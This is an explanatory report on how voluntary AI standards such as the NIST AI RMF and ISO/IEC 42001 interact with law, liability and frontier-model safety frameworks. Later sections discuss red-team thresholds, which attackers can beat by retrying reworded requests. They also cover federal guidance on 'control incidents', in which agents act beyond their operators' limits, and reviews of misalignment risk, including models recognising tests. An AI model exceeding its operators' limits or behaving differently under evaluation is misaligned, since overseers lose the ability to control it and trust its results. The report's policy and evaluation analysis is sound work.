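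The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them. Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The Parliament adopted its position on the amendments on 16 June, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). So in December 2026, a vendor of watchlist software can follow EN 18286 to prepare, but no authority can yet fine it for failing to test under Article 9.

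The committees' work is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asked the Commission to make the process more open. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to comply. Her request matters because a committee that decides how to measure accuracy may also decide, in practice, which systems pass.

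### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of compliance

In May 2024, the AI Office, the Commission unit that helps to enforce the AI Act, signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not completely match the law as adopted. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard is therefore not one of those that can give a certified company a presumption of compliance with the Act.

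In a 2024 brief on standards for the Act, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, called for standards that address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and that apply to individual AI systems. International standards often focus on the organisation instead. ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by requiring an impact assessment, but it still lets the organisation decide what to do about the impacts.

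Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, is the part that most resembles ISO/IEC 42001. Even so, a comparison in webinar slides from BSI (2026) shows that the standard leaves out much of what Article 17 requires.

| What Article 17 requires | The nearest match in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | None |
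| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls that the company can select |
| Procedures for managing data | Controls that the company can select |
| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | None |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | None |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains when companies need another standard, but the differences are real. A certified company can leave verification and validation out of its Statement of Applicability if it justifies the exclusion, while Article 17 gives the provider of a high-risk system no such choice.

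EN 18286 fills these gaps but does not set an error rate. It is also a management standard, and Smith expected it to give a presumption of compliance with Article 17 specifically. A vendor could follow it fully, and its watchlist software could still fail the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it has followed a named standard. Colorado's 2024 law was the best-known example for AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home.

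The law required a company that used a high-risk system to have a risk management programme, and it named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company also had a defence if it discovered and corrected its violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as these. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

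It is unclear what complying with the AI RMF would have meant, since organisations can choose among its subcategories. A company that skipped Measure 2.6 could still have claimed to comply. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to check because it has firm requirements and a certificate, but the certificate might not cover the system that caused the harm.

Colorado repealed and replaced the 2024 law in 2026, as Dhiman notes, so companies can no longer rely on its defence. The old text is still a useful model because other legislatures may copy its approach.

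The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contains a narrower safe harbour. The Act mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, or if it discovers one through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The attorney general enforces the Act and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

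Neither law required a company to meet a particular error rate. The Texas Act encourages testing but creates no general duty to test. Its main prohibitions would not cover a forklift camera that accidentally misses a pedestrian.

Both legislatures also referred to the latest version of a NIST document. This keeps the law up to date, but it lets NIST change the conditions of the defence without a vote in either state. If NIST weakened its advice on testing for bias, for example, a company could qualify for protection with less testing than the legislature intended.

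### A lender with complete records

Suppose a mortgage lender asks applicants to photograph themselves and their identity cards. Software compares the two faces, and the lender rejects anyone whose photos do not match. Suppose also that the lender has documented every subcategory of the AI RMF, set a limit of 2% on wrongful rejections before testing, and measured a rate of 1.5% in its test.

An applicant with dark skin is rejected three times and loses the house she wanted to buy. An investigation finds that the software wrongly rejects 6% of applicants with dark skin and 1% of everyone else. If 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have dark skin, the software wrongly rejects 60 of them and 90 of the other 9,000. The total is 150 people, or 1.5% of all applicants, which matches the test result.

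The lender's records show, in its favour, that it chose a limit before seeing the result, that the software met the limit on average, and that a named executive approved the launch. If the dates and signatures are genuine, the lender cannot have invented its procedure after the complaint.

The lender's records do not prove that the limit was reasonable or that the test was good enough. Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates the fairness issues it has identified in the Map function. The lender identified sex and age, tested for both and filed the results. Its records are complete under its own plan, but the plan had a serious gap because the lender never considered skin colour.

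Under Colorado's 2024 law, the lender could have claimed a presumption of reasonable care if it had also met the law's other duties, such as completing an impact assessment. The attorney general could have tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that NIST's 2019 study of accuracy across demographic groups should have alerted the lender to check for differences.

The separate defence would have depended on how the lender learned of the problem. If its own staff had noticed and corrected the pattern, the lender might have escaped liability under the law, even though the applicant had already lost the house. If it had learned from the attorney general's letter, its complete AI RMF file would not have been enough, because it would not have discovered the violation in the way the law required.

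The applicant could not have sued under the 2024 law herself. She would have had to sue under another law, such as the federal ban on discrimination in lending, and the AI RMF would not have prevented that.

### Government as user and buyer

Governments can also require testing of the AI they use themselves. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets stricter rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that stops forklifts in a federal depot would probably qualify.

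Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the real-world results it expects. If the vendor will not share the model or source code, the agency must test the system another way, such as by sending it inputs and checking the outputs. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, monitor the system once it is running, and train the people who operate it. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to their high-impact systems or stop using those systems.

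The memorandum specifies who must test and requires realistic conditions, but it sets no pass mark. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. OMB can put pressure on an agency that ignores the rules, but a member of the public generally cannot sue to enforce an internal memorandum. In this respect the duty is weaker than the EU's, although it started earlier.

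A government agency can also make a voluntary standard binding on a private company by writing it into a purchasing contract. The US Department of Defense has done this on a large scale in cybersecurity. A rule that took effect in November 2025 turned its certification programme from a policy framework into "binding contractual obligations" for most defence contractors, in the words of the law firm Akin Gump.

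Under the earlier contracts, a supplier that exaggerated its compliance could face legal action. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had to follow a NIST security standard and report a score for its compliance. It reported 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct its report for almost a year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who make false claims for government money.

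An agency would find it harder to bring a similar case over the AI RMF, because NIST provides no score and few requirements that a supplier could clearly fail. A contract requiring "no more than 2% of pedestrians missed in 1,000 trials" would be much easier to enforce than one requiring the supplier to "align with" the framework.

### Bank supervision

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can order a national bank to change its conduct, but its framework for examining banks' use of AI is not binding. The agency issued the framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November to help its examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

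The wording fits this purpose. Controls "could" increase with the consequences of a failure, and a bank "may" document what an AI agent is allowed to do. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the appropriate rigour, frequency and independence of tests may also depend on how much is at stake. Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, so on this point the OCC's framework is even less demanding than Map 1.5 in the AI RMF.

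The OCC gives examiners sensible advice on where to look. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents, because the program can move customers' money. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause material harm, which an average error rate would hide.

The guidance for older kinds of model is no stricter. In April, the OCC and two other federal bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The new version, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers testing and validation of conventional statistical models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

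Banks still have a general duty to operate safely and soundly and to obey consumer law. If a bank let an untested AI agent make payments and the agent sent large sums to the wrong accounts, an examiner could argue that making payments this way was unsafe. The examiner could also use the framework to decide which records to request, but could not accuse the bank of violating its section on testing.

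Whether the OCC then takes formal action depends partly on the bank. The agency's revised enforcement policy focuses on problems that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or legal compliance. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the agency may act against a large or complex bank over practices that it would treat more leniently at a community bank. The OCC may therefore do little about a bank that skips a test without causing a material problem.

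### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A court can give weight to a voluntary standard even if no law mentions it. In a negligence case, an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. US courts often let each side use industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

Following a standard helps the defendant but does not guarantee a win. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm after setting out without working radio receivers, which would have picked up the weather warnings. The court held the owners liable although few tug owners supplied such radios, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

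Another well-known test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose the warehouse company could spend $10,000 to test its forklift camera with crouching dummies and fix the weakness it found. Suppose this would reduce the chance of a serious injury to a visitor over the following year from 2% to 0.5%, and such an injury would cost $1 million. The expected saving is 1.5% of $1 million, or $15,000, so skipping the test looks unreasonable. If the fix had reduced the chance only to 1.5%, the expected saving would have been $5,000, and the company would have had a better defence. Courts seldom calculate this precisely, but the reasoning shows why a complete AI RMF file may not satisfy a judge or jury if the company skipped a worthwhile test.

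Suppose the forklift hits a visiting lorry driver crouching to check a tyre. (In most US states, an injured employee would usually have to claim workers' compensation instead of suing the employer for negligence.) The company had followed Measure 1.1 and recorded that it had not tested for people crouching. The driver's lawyer could obtain this record and use it to show that the company knew about the danger. If the company had kept no record, the lawyer might have argued that a careful company would have followed NIST's advice and noticed the gap.

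The driver would still have to prove that the missing test made a difference. If the driver had suddenly moved into the forklift's path from a metre away, the forklift might not have stopped in time even with a perfect camera.

Akin Gump predicted in 2023 that the AI RMF would "likely be used to assess reasonableness". This is plausible, but it was a forecast, not a report of a court ruling. The framework is also flexible enough that both sides in a lawsuit could cite it. The defendant could argue that the framework let it set its own risk tolerance, while the claimant could cite the advice on testing in realistic conditions.

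Some courts exclude evidence of compliance with safety standards in strict product liability cases, which concern whether a product was defective, not whether its maker was careful. In 2023, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a decision to keep a jury from hearing that a scaffold met industry and government safety standards. A forklift maker there might therefore be unable to defend itself against a strict liability claim by showing that it complied with a standard.

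The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The company can try to rebut this presumption, but it could eventually give the AI Act's testing duties more weight in compensation claims.

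### False and unsupported safety claims

Consumer-protection law can turn a voluntary test into an obligation for companies that advertise. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive claims and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. A forklift maker that advertises a camera as detecting "99.9% of pedestrians" therefore needs good evidence for that figure, even if no safety law requires a test.

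The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, shows how a voluntary test can become evidence. IntelliVision advertised its software as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims and pointed out that its algorithms were not among the top 100 in NIST's tests. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

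The agency has continued to bring such cases under its current leadership. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its developers had trained it on academic writing. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

The same principle applies to claims about standards. A company that falsely advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is being deceptive. A company that has the certificate could also be deceptive if it uses it to suggest that an independent laboratory found its cameras safe. "We follow the NIST framework" is harder to disprove, because a company that followed only a few subcategories could still say it.

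A company can avoid most of the risk of a deception case by making no claims about accuracy. The FTC can still challenge unfair conduct, as it did with Rite Aid, but it then has to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. A company that makes no claims may attract less attention than one that advertises its accuracy, even if its camera is worse.

### Does legal recognition reward paperwork?

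One objection to safe harbours is that they encourage companies to produce whatever documents earn the protection. A consultant could write a policy for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories in a few weeks without testing any cameras. A small company with an excellent camera could then be worse off in court than a large company with a poor one, because the large company kept better records.

Supporters can reply that documents give regulators something to inspect. When records are incomplete, problems are harder to see, as when gaps in Rite Aid's alert records hid how often its system was wrong. Colorado's 2024 law let the attorney general demand a company's risk management policy and impact assessments. In Texas, the attorney general can ask which metrics a company used to evaluate its system and what limitations it knew about. An investigator with these records can find a weak test much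 faster than one who starts with only the injury.

If a company has no legal protection, its lawyers might advise engineers not to write down what they failed to test, because an injured person could later use the record to sue. A legal defence for companies that find and correct their own faults gives them a reason to look for and record those faults.

The reply is convincing only if the records contain real results and somebody has the time and expertise to read them. It also depends on the kind of protection the law gives. If the lender gets a rebuttable presumption, the attorney general can use the lender's file to show that it never tested for skin colour. But if the lender gets complete immunity for substantially following a framework, the case could end before anyone examines whether it ran that test.

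A legislature could answer much of the objection by making the protection depend on a specific test. For example, the lender might have to test the software on at least 300 applicants with dark skin and keep the error rate for that group below its 2% limit. If the true error rate were 6%, the software would wrongly reject about 18 of 300 applicants. The 95% confidence interval for that result is roughly 3.6% to 9.3%, which is entirely above the limit, so the software would clearly fail, however complete the rest of the file was.

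## What do voluntary standards ask of the most capable AI models?

Under the voluntary standards, developers of the most capable AI models should plan tests for dangerous abilities, set minimum thresholds before release and keep the results. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. Several developers also publish safety frameworks. These can be more specific than NIST's documents, but each company can rewrite its own. California and the EU have turned some of these practices into legal duties.

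People often call the most capable AI models frontier models. They are harder to fit into the AI RMF than a single-purpose system such as a forklift camera, because nobody can list everything they will be used for. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, a 2023 analysis from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compared the AI RMF with what OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for failures, then trained the model to avoid many of those they found. FAS could match these steps to the Map, Measure and Manage functions, but NIST provided no metrics for judging whether they were adequate. Under Map 1.1, developers should also understand and document the settings in which people will use their system. FAS thought GPT-4 had far too many settings to document, except at a very abstract level.

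### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, adapts the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. President Biden ordered NIST to write it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the Profile is still one of the documents that can support a legal defence in Texas.

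NIST identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias
- unhealthy relationships between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- misinformation and disinformation
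- cyberattacks, including attacks on the AI system itself
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- poorly vetted data and software from third parties

The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions for managing these risks. Each has a code that links it to the AI RMF, so MS-2.6-006 is the sixth action under Measure 2.6. NIST does not expect every organisation to take every action, and it suggests none for some subcategories. Many of the actions concern the provenance of content, such as whether a photo came from an AI system. These do little to show whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

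NIST limited the Profile to risks for which it had evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Its 12 risks do not include a model escaping its developer's control. Some of its evidence is also dated. NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" of the company's own models, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

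### One test, from risk to record

A developer that wants to know whether its new chatbot would help people carry out cyberattacks could build a test from six of NIST's suggested actions.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-003 | Write a test plan and response policy before developing a highly capable model | Plans a test every three months |
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds and review them when deciding on release | Allows harmful answers to at most 2% of malicious requests |
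| MS-1.3-003 | Check that the people running exercises such as red teaming are not developing the same model | Uses a team from another department |
| MS-2.6-006 | Verify that the system properly handles malicious requests | Sends 1,000 requests and gets 12 harmful answers |
| MS-2.3-003 | Share the results with people who can approve the release | Reports a rate of 1.2% to the responsible executive |
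| GV-1.5-003 | Keep a history of tests under a retention policy | Stores the results for five years |

This is better than the AI RMF alone. The developer writes its plan before building the model, and the threshold is part of the release decision, so it would be harder to choose a convenient limit after seeing the results. But NIST does not define "properly", and it lets the developer decide on the 2%, the 1,000 requests and how difficult they are.

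The 1.2% could also be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If each reworded request had an independent 1.2% chance of success, 50 tries would have a 45% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. Unlike a pedestrian in front of a forklift camera, an attacker searches for the inputs that the system handles worst. A more useful threshold might therefore limit how often a skilled tester succeeds within, say, 40 hours of work. The Profile has a separate action for regularly evaluating whether people can get around the safeguards (MS-2.6-007), but it sets no such limit.

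NIST also suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk and a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. The developer judges how large the risk is in both cases.

### Guidance for catastrophes

Before NIST finished version 1.0 of the AI RMF, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted short passages that NIST could add to expand the framework's coverage of extreme risks, in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They recommended that developers look for possible misuse, include catastrophes in their risk assessments, identify harms to human rights, and report the factors that could make a catastrophe more likely. They also adapted an existing NIST scale for rating the size of an impact, adding factors that could lead to catastrophic consequences for society.

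Barrett and colleagues wanted guidance that was clear, affordable, compatible with how businesses already manage risk, and likely to remain usable for ten years. They also wanted it to be "measurable or at least documentable". An auditor should be able to check that the developer had followed a particular practice, even if nobody could estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

That is a reasonable approach to a risk nobody can measure. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could confirm that the developer followed the procedure without knowing whether the developer's risk rating was right.

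They left some harder topics for later, such as how to measure a model's potential to improve itself, and recommended a separate profile for general-purpose AI. Researchers at their university, the University of California, Berkeley, had produced such a profile by October 2023.

That month, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, noted that NIST had a catalogue of about 1,000 detailed controls for cybersecurity but nothing equivalent for AI. They also found gaps in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. The missing measures included pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, and plans for monitoring models and responding to incidents after deployment. The reviews are especially important for testing because, without them, a company could test a model thoroughly,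 find a serious problem and release it anyway without breaking a commitment.

### The federal documents of autumn 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. An agent is a system that can take actions by itself, such as running software or sending messages.

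The agencies are concerned with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Tricking an agent into doing something harmful does not count, because the agent followed an attacker's instruction. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents, including to the government.

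The agencies advise developers to test the controls around an agent before relying on them, using both people and AI systems as testers, but to use AI testers only where their mistakes could not harm critical systems. This is a useful addition to the Generative AI Profile, since testing whether a chatbot refuses bad requests would not show whether the developer can stop an agent that has exceeded its task. But the agencies do not specify how many attempts the controls should withstand or what success rate is good enough. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria for how severe an incident is and list severity scores as a topic for future work, so two companies could rate the same incident differently.

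The other new document is about "uplift", or how much a model improves people's ability to do something, such as a task that could contribute to a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. As a draft of best practices, it does not require developers to run uplift studies. An agreed method could still be valuable, because a developer's choices in designing a study can easily determine the result.

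Suppose researchers give 80 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of a dangerous one, and let half of them use the model. Twelve of the 40 people with the model succeed, compared with six of the 40 without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model (30% versus 15%), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the developer could truthfully announce that it found no statistically significant uplift. It would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

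A forklift maker needs a large trial to demonstrate a low miss rate, but a developer that treats "not significant" as "safe" in an uplift study benefits from using fewer volunteers, because a smaller study is less likely to detect a real effect. A standard could prevent this by requiring the developer to show that the whole confidence interval for uplift lies below an agreed limit.

If the comparison group can use last year's model, the study measures only what the new model adds. Suppose a developer allows each model to raise the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over its predecessor, and each new model raises it by 8. Every release would pass, but after five releases the success rate would be 40 points higher. Comparing each model with the same baseline, such as people using only a search engine, would show the total increase.

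### When the company writes the threshold

Companies' own safety frameworks typically describe dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the safeguards the company intends to have in place if it does. They can be quite specific because each covers a single company's models. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls it a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. (Anthropic also obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but that covers its management system.)

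A company that follows the AI RMF sets its own risk tolerance but cannot change the framework, whereas a company that writes its own policy can change any part of it. Anthropic revised its policy three times in about ten weeks, with versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. NIST has kept version 1.0 of the AI RMF for almost four years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

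Frequent revisions can improve a policy by fixing a badly worded threshold, adopting a better test or making the policy stricter. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its policy, so outsiders can check what it has changed, but they cannot veto a change.

The biggest change to Anthropic's policy came in February 2026, when version 3 dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin later included this change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz summarises.

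Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. In his view, a company that stops alone loses its influence while competitors continue. He also listed safety measures that he said had been commercially costly, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and support for California's frontier AI law.

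The argument may be right about competition, but it weakens the policy as a safety standard. A threshold for pausing is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is one of the main reasons it would. If the company can continue because its competitors are continuing, outsiders cannot tell from a test result whether it will pause.

Anthropic has since shown that a company can hold back a model without such a commitment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay on 30 November. Amodei said it could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This is a real cost for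 a company that sells access to its models. But Anthropic itself decided to pause, and it will also decide in January whether its progress is satisfactory.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and does not argue that voluntary action is enough. Amodei writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

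Some of Anthropic's voluntary goals are concrete. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026, which was to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said in advance how it would make the comparison. It declared the goal complete on 6 October. Few of NIST's suggested actions are as easy to check, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

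### What outside reviewers could see

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which resemble the safety cases that engineers write for driverless cars. The August report covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and breaks its argument into numbered claims with supporting evidence. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

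ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. A voluntary report can evidently contain information that is embarrassing for the company.

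In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

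If the models under review were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument will be weaker for the next, more capable model. The conclusion had already become less reassuring since March, when METR (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible". METR said in that review that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence.

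The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions.

METR had much more access for two reviews it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. So an outside expert can study extensive private data and still be unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Even if METR had been certain, it had no power to make Anthropic act beyond telling the public.

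Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and it would be a good argument for showing the evidence to a regulator who must keep it confidential.

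### Where duties have become law

Three laws now cover frontier developers directly, although New York's has not yet taken effect.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
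| Main duty on testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Similar to California's | Developers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

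California's law places more extensive duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. It could cite the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not have to adopt either. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer fails to follow its published framework or makes false statements about following it.

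This makes a company's promises enforceable without dictating what they must be. If a developer's framework requires 300 hours of adversarial testing before a release and the developer does only 30, it has broken the law. If the framework requires only "appropriate testing", the attorney general would find a violation much harder to prove. The developer can also lower the requirement to 30 hours if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

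The law may even give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin criticised the compliance framework as weaker and said it contained no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei again defended it on grounds of flexibility. It makes sense for a company to keep ambitious goals in a document that no prosecutor can enforce, but this leaves the public with a stricter document that is only voluntary.

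The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have decided that a developer's own threshold was too loose. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Under the amended law, developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

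The EU's rules come closest to requiring a particular kind of test. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers must evaluate the most capable models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model falls under these stricter rules if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can use the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties in another way.

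The code contains more about test design than any of the American documents. Signatories agree to set measurable risk tiers and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under their own criteria. Their testers should try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Signatories should also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable ones.

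Signatories still choose where the tiers begin. But the Commission sees the framework and the test results, can evaluate the model itself, and can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that set a very loose threshold would therefore have to defend it to the Commission, which has the power to reject it. This arrangement resembles the "affirmative safety" proposal of Wasil and colleagues, except that the EU has not set a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe.

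### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

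On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These interventions give developers a strong reason to give the government their next model early and wait for its reaction, even if no rule requires them to.

This is arguably not licensing, because a developer does not need to apply for permission and skipping the voluntary review is not in itself an offence. Export controls are a separate power that the government could have used without the June order. The two episodes might also be exceptional. But the difference would matter little to a company that expected the government to block its model if it did not cooperate.

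In the AI RMF, NIST describes many aspects of a good test but has no power over the developer. Under this arrangement, the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, but its testing framework is still secret, so a developer outside the process cannot know what result would lead the government to object. A conventional licensing system would normally include public criteria, reasons for each decision and a way to appeal.

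## Do voluntary standards change what organisations do?

Voluntary standards sometimes improve how organisations behave, but the best evidence comes from industries older than AI. Researchers have checked whether AI companies kept their voluntary promises, but that doesn't show whether their systems did less harm. Studies of chemicals, manufacturing and pollution control have measured harm more directly. Their results suggest that outside audits can help, and that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor.

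### Who uses the AI standards?

Few reliable figures exist on how many organisations use the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Users of the AI RMF do not have to register, and a company that follows three of its 72 subcategories can call itself a user. Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 are easier to count, but a simple count does not distinguish a company that certified one department from one that certified its whole business.

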